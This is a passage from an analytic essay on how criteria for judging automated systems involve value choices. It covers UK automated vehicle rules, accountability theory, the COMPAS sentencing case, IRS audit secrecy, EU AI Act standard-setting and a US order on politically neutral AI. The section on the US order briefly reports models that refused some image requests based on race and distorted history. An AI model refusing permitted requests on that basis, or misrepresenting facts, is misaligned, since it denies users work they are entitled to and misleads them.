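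The statement was still a draft in early December 2026. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation closed on 9 September and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the statement in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Until the statement takes effect, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act. The department expects the wider rules to be ready in the second half of 2027.

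Human competence also matters. The Act requires the company responsible for a vehicle to be reputable, financially sound and competent to meet its obligations. But a careless repair could make a car dangerous even after it had passed every test, and the Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, objects that the draft principles set no standard for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

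Testers could measure how often such technicians make mistakes, just as they can measure a searcher's recall or compare a vehicle's crashes with those of any group of drivers. But someone has to choose the pass mark, the share of documents a court will let a search miss, and which drivers a car has to match. Britain is making that last choice in public, and Parliament will vote on it. The minister who has to apply words like "acceptably" and "disproportionate" will still decide much of it.

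## Accountability and transparency

If an authorised self-driving car kills a cyclist, the person who has to answer for the death could be the manufacturer, the technician who recalibrated a sensor or the minister who approved the model. The car's earlier safety record doesn't determine which. IEEE's third condition, accountability, concerns how people assign this responsibility, so testing the car can't establish it. Two cities could buy the same software, with the same error rate, and only one might have an official who must explain each mistake to a court.

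### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

People often use "accountable" as general praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complains that the idea has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

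Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined career. They don't have to follow every time, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. By this definition, publishing data is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine the data or act on it.

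Bovens treats whether an accountability relationship exists as a yes-or-no question of fact. But to create one, somebody has to settle who must answer, to whom, for what, by which standard and with what possible consequences, for example when a benefits agency's software wrongly stops a disabled woman's payments.

Evidence can do a lot to establish who did what. Records might show that a supplier built the software around a free component written for another purpose, that a manager chose the threshold, and that a caseworker approved the result without reading the file. Bovens calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors the problem of many hands, and describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can hold the agency liable as a body, make its director take the blame, treat every employee as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution.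 He considers the last the fairest, but outsiders often find it hard to work out who contributed what. The records can't settle whether fairness to the employees matters more than a quick answer for the woman.

Someone with a complaint against an agency could take it to several forums. Bovens lists five kinds: voters and politicians, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional associations, and clients or interest groups. A court might find that the agency acted lawfully, while an auditor might find that it saved money and a disability charity might find that it was cruel. Which of these forums should have power over the agency is a political question, though anyone can look up which ones have it now.

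The agency might have to answer for its spending, its procedures or its results. If the staff followed every rule and the woman still lost her money, evidence can establish both facts, but someone has to decide whether the agency answers for its procedures or for the result. The forum also needs a standard. If that standard is reasonable care, evidence can show how often the agency checked its software, but not how often a reasonable agency would have. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who makes a similar distinction between establishing the facts and formulating and applying the norms by which a forum judges them.

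Suppose a supplier can save £50,000 by skipping a test and would face a £1 million fine if caught. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected fine is only £20,000, so a supplier that cares only about money will skip the test. Evidence about enforcement can therefore show that a penalty is too weak to deter, but not how severe a punishment the supplier deserves or whether the caseworker should lose her job over a mistake that the software encouraged.

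Once somebody has made all these choices, the criterion is conditionally neutral. If the law requires the agency's director to explain every wrongful refusal to an ombudsman within 30 days or pay compensation, an inspector can check compliance without approving of the law.

### IEEE's two definitions

IEEE's law chapter requires clear lines of responsibility among people, while IEEE's other definition requires the system to give "an unambiguous rationale" for its decisions. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. The 2019 book's commentary on the second definition also mentions apportioning blame, so its writers may have expected one to lead to the other.

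Suppose a city's parking software fines every driver who stays longer than 120 minutes, and prints the rule and the recorded times on each ticket. The reason for each fine is clear. But if a camera's clock is wrong, the city may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the camera's manufacturer, and the driver may find nobody who can cancel the fine.

A hospital might have the opposite problem. It reads scans with a neural network whose individual answers no one can explain. But it must compensate patients for missed tumours, and a named radiologist must answer to a medical tribunal for using the network. She can justify its use by citing good test results. The hospital has assigned responsibility even though it cannot explain each decision.

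IEEE describes measures for testing the quality of a rationale, including unambiguity, how far the explanation gives a single outcome for each case, and fidelity, how closely it agrees with the full system. These qualities can conflict with making the explanation easy to understand. "We refuse loans to people who earn less than £45,000" is simple and unambiguous, but if the software also considers debts, this explanation will be wrong about some applicants.

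Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't justify a decision. In one of IEEE's examples, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that he would have received a loan if he had earned £45,000. He knows what would have to change, but someone at the bank still has to justify the choice of £45,000.

IEEE suggests a map of roles that traces each important decision to an individual, as evidence that people have apportioned responsibility. It also wants police forces and similar agencies to have review boards that include groups representing both defendants and victims of crime. The map identifies the actors and the boards supply a forum, but IEEE doesn't specify what a board could do to anyone it found at fault.

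### Deciding who sees what

A forum can't judge conduct it knows nothing about, so accountability requires some transparency. But disclosure can harm privacy, security or a company's trade secrets. Economou describes the aim as a balance between "legitimate grounds for withholding information" and the needs of a "legitimate inquiry". People who disagree about disclosure will usually also disagree about which grounds and inquiries are legitimate.

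IEEE offers a table to help with this. It lists 15 kinds of information, from who developed a system to its complete source code, and four groups who might want it: operators, the people the system is used to judge, a "public interest steward" and the general public. Of the 60 cells, 59 contain a question mark, and the other is marked "not applicable", since operators presumably know they are operating AI. Leaving the answers open is reasonable because they depend on circumstances, but two agencies could fill in the table in opposite ways and both claim to be transparent.

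Some disclosures are also poor evidence of whether a system works. IEEE compares reading an algorithm to learning how a company manufactures a drug. Only a clinical trial would show whether the drug cures anyone.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

A Wisconsin case shows what a defendant can lose when a company keeps its method secret. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison,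 followed by five under supervision.

He asked for a new sentencing hearing. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains, he made three claims about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures:

- He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but he couldn't check how COMPAS weighed his answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret.
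- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score was based on how groups of people behave.
- COMPAS took his gender into account.

The court unanimously ruled against Loomis. On the first claim, it distinguished his case from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that defendants couldn't see. Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. He could have checked the answers, such as the figure of 12 previous arrests, and corrected any mistakes, or argued that other evidence showed the score to be wrong.

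This answers only part of his complaint. A score might add one point for each arrest and 10 for being under 25. A 24-year-old with two arrests could confirm that both facts were correct and never learn that his age accounted for 10 of his 12 points, so he could not argue that his age counted for too much.

On the second claim, the court agreed that a sentence determined by group data might violate due process, but held that a score could help a judge who also considered other factors. On the third, it reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. It added that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on his gender. Yet the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender because the method was secret, a situation IEEE calls a paradox.

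The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

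- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a study validating it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

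Loomis's judge did not know about all of these cautions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because the judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

Researchers could carry out the missing Wisconsin study, and the court wanted the warning updated if they did. But no study could settle whether a company's trade secret should outweigh a prisoner's interest in challenging his score. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court had failed to protect due process. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017).

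In Bovens's terms, the sentencing judge was accountable, because a higher court reviewed the judge's reasons and could have ordered a new hearing. Northpointe didn't have to explain itself to anyone in the case. It offered to file a brief about COMPAS's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the refusal a mistake. She wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem" and that its questions to both sides' lawyers had produced few answers.

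### Tax audits and the case for secrecy

Northpointe's reason for secrecy was commercial. Tax authorities keep their audit criteria secret because people who know the criteria can avoid being selected. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, withholds the "DIF scores" that help it choose which returns to audit. In an email reproduced in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an IRS lawyer cited a federal statute that protects the agency's selection standards.

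Suppose the IRS audits everyone who claims more than $10,000 for a home office, which selects 1,000 people, 400 of whom are cheating. If the IRS publishes the rule, 300 of the cheats might claim $9,900 instead. The rule would then select 700 people, including only 100 cheats, so the share of audits that find cheating would fall from 40% to 14%. Disclosure would make the system less effective without sparing the 600 honest people an audit. IEEE accepts that secrecy can be justified here, and notes that a flagged return goes to a human examiner rather than leading to an automatic decision.

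The rule can be reviewed even if it is kept from the public. IEEE suggests that a trusted third party could see sensitive information and answer questions of public interest without revealing the details. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration does something similar. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), published with sensitive passages removed, found that the IRS had no process for establishing whether its AI models selected returns better than earlier methods did. The public therefore learned that important evidence was missing without learning how to avoid an audit.

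An inspector can also question what the agency is trying to achieve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, criticised the IRS for judging an audit-selection pilot by the revenue it brought in. Revenue depends on how much tax people failed to pay, not only on whether they broke the rules. An agency that wants revenue will prefer finding one large error to finding ten small ones, while someone who thinks the law should apply equally to everyone may object.

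### A demand that opponents can share

Accountability involves many value choices, but people with opposed ethical views might still accept it as a criterion. Hardly anyone thinks officials with power over others should never have to explain themselves, and Bovens calls accountability a concept "that no one can be against". He describes three purposes it can serve. Those who want popular control can use it to help voters direct officials, those who fear the state can use it to prevent abuses of power, and those who care most about results can use it to make agencies learn from their mistakes. All three groups could support a law requiring the benefits agency to explain its errors to someone who can penalise it. In the Loomis case, too, the court and the defendant agreed that people have a right to be sentenced on accurate information.

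This is a strong case for common acceptability, but agreement weakens as the criterion becomes more specific. Bovens points out that the three purposes can conflict. Courts that overturn laws may prevent abuses of power but also limit what elected politicians can do. Strict controls against corruption may make officials so preoccupied with procedure that they stop learning.

People also disagree about whom an organization should be accountable to. IEEE discusses Sentiment Meter, a technology that helps New York's police gauge what residents think of them. If the police must explain to "the public" how it works, they could report to elected officials, or they could tell more to the communities most affected by stop-and-frisk searches. A civil liberties campaigner and a police union could both want an accountable police force and still disagree about whom the police should answer to.

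The Memphis police held more than 200 meetings with residents about software that predicted where crimes would happen. IEEE credits the meetings with winning public support but doubts that such meetings are enough to address concerns about bias. It would take an expert with access to the data to find out whether the predictions relied on biased arrest records. Residents who distrust the police might not accept an expert the police chose.

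An organisation could also satisfy the criterion with paperwork alone. A certifier may look for whatever evidence is easiest to check, such as a chart of responsibilities or a signed policy. These can be useful. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* concluded that consistently documenting and reviewing the reasons for selecting returns can reduce error and unfairness. But an agency can keep excellent records even if nobody ever faces consequences. In Wisconsin, an official could meet the duty to warn judges by pasting the same paragraph into every report. IEEE observed in 2021 that "no one is held accountable" when someone spends too long in jail because of a wrong risk score.

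Checking for consequences is harder because, on Bovens's definition, they only have to be possible. If nobody at an agency has ever faced a penalty, that may be because its staff are careful or because the forum it answers to is powerless. An inspector could tell the difference by checking, for each of 50 known errors, who had to explain it, whether the victim received compensation, and whether anyone changed the software or was penalized.

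TIGTA recommended that the IRS measure whether its models deliver the expected benefits, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. A later inspection could establish whether it had done so. If it had not, Congress or the Treasury would have to decide whether a lack of staff was a good enough excuse.

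## Who writes the criteria: European standards for the AI Act

An inspector checking whether a company tests its software properly needs a written rule to check against. Committees run by private organisations are writing technical standards that will supply many of these rules for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The committees face many of the choices described so far, including which errors to count and how many to tolerate.

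### From a law to a test

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products in two layers. Legislators set broad "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical details. For example, a law might require lifts to be safe, and a standard might specify how much weight their cables must hold. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, political decisions were originally meant to stay with the EU's institutions.

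The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its essential requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. People can support all of these and still disagree about what counts as meeting them. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, which has to be "appropriate", or for the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions, which under Article 9 must be "judged to be acceptable".

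In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to write the standards. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act had become law. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, the standards have to cover ten subjects. These are the eight above, plus quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system before it goes on sale.

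JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint its experts. The committee's official scope, reproduced on iTeh's catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes supporting EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values", so it does not exclude values from the committee's work.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and the original request, and can then cite it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. According to the Commission's request, once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the essential requirements that the standard covers.

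This presumption of conformity is valuable to companies. A company that follows a cited standard on record-keeping doesn't have to prove from scratch that its logs are good enough, and an authority that thinks they aren't has to explain why. A company may instead show in some other way that it complies, but it then has to work out for itself what would count as proof.

Someone can make a value choice at every step:

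| Step | Who decides | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | European Parliament and national governments | Which uses are high-risk and which harms matter |
| Request | European Commission | Which subjects need a standard and whom it should protect |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Which metrics and tests to require, and whether to set a minimum score |
| Enquiry and vote | National standards bodies, after public comments | Whether the draft is good enough to publish |
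| Citation | European Commission | Whether the standard protects people as well as the Act requires |
| Use | Provider | Whatever the standard leaves open |

Voters can hold the Parliament and national governments responsible for their choices, and the Parliament can dismiss the Commission. Most of the controversy is about the choices that JTC 21 and the providers make.

### Late drafts and a faster procedure

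The Joint Research Centre reported that JTC 21 had often struggled to agree on what the standards should cover, which led to delays. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in to get the standards finished by the end of 2026.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the boards asked that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry's outcome was positive and the national bodies skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

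Leaving comments until later is harmless if they concern the wording of a definition. But suppose a draft standard describes how to test software that monitors online exams for cheating. During the enquiry, an association of blind people points out that the software may treat a blind student's eye movements as suspicious, and that the draft doesn't require anyone to test for this. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the standard could come into use without requiring that test, and providers could benefit from the presumption of conformity until JTC 21 finished the next version.

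CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They at least stated this value choice openly. The enquiry remains open to everyone, and national bodies that share the association's concern can vote against the draft at that stage.

In 2026, EU legislators responded to the delays by postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, they moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Without the postponement, companies would have had to follow the Act's broad requirements with no standards to guide them. But people who apply for jobs through automated systems will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Elected politicians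 made this trade-off, but they faced it because the committee was slow.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures, including for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents, and to set out who is responsible for what.

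In early December 2026, the standards on risk management and accuracy, which matter more for deciding whether a system is good enough, were still drafts. A provider of hiring software can therefore use a cited standard to organise its testing department, but has none for how accurate the software should be or how to measure that accuracy.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this criticism before the Act was passed, when they analysed the Commission's first proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights and where consumer groups often lacked the resources to take part.

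The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since accepted part of this argument. In a letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical questions. For example, a committee that writes a test for bias has to decide whether to require equal error rates, equal precision or only a report of both, and the COMPAS dispute showed that it can't make that decision just by getting better data.

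Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, objects to the membership of JTC 21. Of the 143 members the group counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, however, the European Commission cited a survey, begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could count as corporate in the first and independent in the second. Outsiders can't easily check this, since CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations. Even the Commission says it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

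Trade unions have a further objection, which would apply even if the committee's membership were balanced. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has long held that standards should not settle matters that belong to legislation or collective bargaining. For instance, unions expect to negotiate whether an employer may use software to rank warehouse workers by speed. If a standard describes an acceptable way to do it, the employer can present the practice as a technical matter on which experts have already agreed.

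Defenders of the system reply first that it is more open than its critics suggest. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards so far, with people from industry, small firms, universities and non-governmental organisations. JTC 21 publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help all interested groups take part. Anyone can comment during the enquiry. EU law also gives a formal role to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. All four follow JTC 21's work, and ETUC leads a task group that tries to make the committee more inclusive.

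These are real opportunities to influence a standard, but not everyone can afford to use them. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, not just AI. A large software company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, and it has a commercial reason to do so. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are among the four organisations' main difficulties. ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mostly to monitor the AI standards without joining the technical discussions. National delegations don't fully solve the problem, because national standards bodies are often private associations and their experts don't answer to voters.

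"Industry" also covers companies with different interests. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A start-up might want a short, cheap list of tests, while a large company could benefit from a demanding standard that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Counting corporate experts doesn't show which of these interests has more influence.

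The second defence is that the work needs people who know how AI systems are built and tested. The Commission adds that companies can reasonably take a central role because they are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for having engineers from industry on the committee. An engineer at a company that makes hiring software may know better than anyone what it would cost to halve the number of qualified applicants the software rejects. But that knowledge doesn't qualify her to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost, and her employer would have to pay for the improvement.

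The third defence is that the Act still applies. Standards are voluntary, and a company that follows one can still break the law. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw it. These safeguards reduce the committee's power over rights, but probably by less than it seems. Anjinho noted that following a harmonised standard can be a company's only practical way to show that it complies with a product safety law. Objections also come late, when companies may already have designed their products around the standard.

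### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained first to the European Commission that the public could see neither the minutes of the committee's meetings nor a list of participants. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standards organisations, but said that participants could not share the minutes widely with the public because of data protection and copyright.

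In July 2025, the group complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of the clients whom consultants represent. It also wanted a better balance of interests. Its legal argument relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

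The Commission gave three main reasons for refusing to impose such rules. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. Finally, it argued that applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

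The last argument is strong against a ban on conflicts of interest, but requiring experts to name their employers and clients would not exclude any companies. The first argument may be right about the law. But the committee has made its choices by the time a standard takes effect, so anyone who wants to influence the standard needs to see the draft and the reasons for it earlier. The concern about sales gives CEN and CENELEC a reason to keep the text of a draft confidential, but it is harder to see how publishing a list of participants would reduce their sales.

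Secrecy also affects whether the value choices in a standard count as openly stated. Suppose JTC 21 considers requiring separate error rates for disabled applicants and decides not to. A reader of the published standard would see only the tests it requires. She might never learn that the committee had considered the idea, let alone who opposed it or why.

Anjinho returned to the question in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

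The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced this on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

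The Commission can say that the Ombudsman independently examined its supervision and found no wrongdoing, while Corporate Europe Observatory can say that she shared its concern about openness. But she judged the Commission's conduct, not whether JTC 21 represents the right people or has chosen the right tests. She also can't force the Commission to act, and EN 18286 had already been applicable for six weeks when she made her suggestions.

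In its position paper *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, calls for stronger, independent and participatory oversight of both the standards and the checks on individual systems.

### Prescribing a process

To avoid ruling on how much risk is acceptable, standards bodies often describe the steps a company must follow and let the company choose the level of risk. For example, ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify them. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes JTC 21's standards as similarly focused on procedure and documentation.

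Suppose two companies sell hiring software. The first allows its software to wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and the second allows 15%. Each company writes down its reasons, tests the software, gets a manager's signature and reviews complaints every year. An auditor could correctly report that both followed the same process standard. But under these limits, if 10,000 qualified people applied through each system, the first could wrongly reject up to 200 and the second up to 1,500.

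The standard in this example is conditionally neutral, and it lets the committee avoid choosing a limit. The companies choose it instead, and this is still a value choice because the limit affects thousands of applicants.

There are good reasons to let companies set the limit themselves. No single limit would suit every use, and a company usually knows its product better than a committee does. If the company has to record its limit and its reasons, an inspector can see the choice and ask the company to justify it.

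But rejected applicants rarely find out that the software was wrong about them, so the second company may lose little by setting its limit at 15%. Presumption of conformity could make this worse. If the Commission cited a risk-management standard that accepted any limit with a documented justification, the second company could argue that the law presumed its risks acceptable. An authority that disagreed would have to show why 15% was too high.

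A process standard also contains value choices, starting with what it counts as a risk. JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission rejected it for the purposes of Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. The international standard is mainly about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. If hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, a company could follow the standard's approach by estimating the chance of a lawsuit. Under the Act's approach, it would have to consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of them would ever sue.

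The Commission's criteria make it hard for JTC 21 to leave everything to providers. Officials assess standards with a checklist they share with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

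If the committee lets providers choose their own limits, two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product, depending on whether they find the provider's reasons convincing. If it sets the limits itself, the inspectors will agree, but only because the committee, a private body, has decided how many qualified applicants a company may wrongly reject.

The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This fits poorly with EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work, and with IEEE's view that a system deserves trust only if competent people operate it. The rule was designed for lifts and toys, and it makes more sense when a product behaves much the same whoever made it or uses it.

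### Other places to put the decision

The Commission could make some of these choices itself by writing "common specifications", which the Act allows in place of harmonised standards that are missing or inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests using them for safety and rights concerns that the standards don't address. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to take on questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. A limit set by the Commission would have a clearer democratic basis than one set by JTC 21, but the Commission would need enough expertise to choose it well. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no current plans for common specifications and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

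The Commission has since proposed to change the whole system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission wants to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small businesses.

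Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a different solution in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024). They argue that standards bodies can deal with hard ethical questions in three ways. The first is to answer the questions themselves, although standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. The second is to look for an existing consensus and write it into the standard, as one major standards organisation has usually done. Where no consensus exists, this tends to leave the questions to developers or users, and the standard can give a false sense of safety. The third, which the paper proposes, is to require ethical disclosure by default.

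Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer the third way, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require a minimum set of tests and make providers document and publish the results. People closer to the decision would then judge whether a system was acceptable in their own circumstances. In the hiring example, both companies would have to publish how many qualified applicants their software rejects, and an employer could refuse to buy the one with the 15% limit.

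This would clearly improve on a process standard that leaves the 15% figure in the company's files, and it would limit how much a provider could decide on its own. But the committee would still choose which results providers had to report. If it required only an overall error rate, the reported figure would not show that the software rejected older applicants twice as often as younger ones.

The proposal also depends on who acts on the information. A hospital that buys melanoma software has a professional duty to the patients whom the software's errors would harm, and could ask some of them what they think. An employer might choose the hiring system that wrongly rejects more people, because it is cheaper or leaves fewer candidates to interview. Existing staff might be able to object through a works council, but rejected applicants have no representative on it.

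## Making political neutrality a criterion: United States federal policy

European lawmakers left it to committees and companies to decide how accurate an AI system should be. In the United States, the government has asked its suppliers for evidence that their language models are politically neutral. A supplier can't prove this until someone defines neutrality, and people with opposed values may disagree about the definition.

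### The executive order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

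The government's stated reason is that ideology makes models unreliable. When he signed the order, Trump said more bluntly that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported. The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

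Most people would probably object to all three, but for different reasons. The first model got history wrong, which anyone can check. A tester could catch the second by changing one word in a request and comparing the answers, though calling the difference a fault assumes that people of all races deserve the same treatment. The third made a moral judgement that almost everyone would reject, and no historical record or experiment could show it was mistaken.

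The order's definition of DEI is much more controversial. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also using concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Suppose a federal health official asks a model about the racial bias in the health-cost software, and the answer mentions research on how doctors perceive Black patients. One official could call this answer truthful, and another could object that it relies on the concept of unconscious bias. "Ideological dogma" is a thick concept, because it both describes a belief and condemns it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that the order defines political bias partly by the government's own position on disputed issues. Brookings, a think tank, asked what freedom from such dogmas means in practice.

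The federal government can defend its right to set the criterion by saying that it is only acting as a customer, but that doesn't make the criterion neutral. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate the models that private companies sell to each other, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An elected government may decide what to buy, as a hospital may.

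The order also accepts openness in place of neutrality in some cases. A vendor can meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). The order forbids developers only from "intentionally" building in partisan judgements, so a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training data would not break that rule. It might still break the same principle's requirement that the model be neutral.

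### From principles to contracts

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. His memo restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It required agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their buying policies by 11 March 2026.

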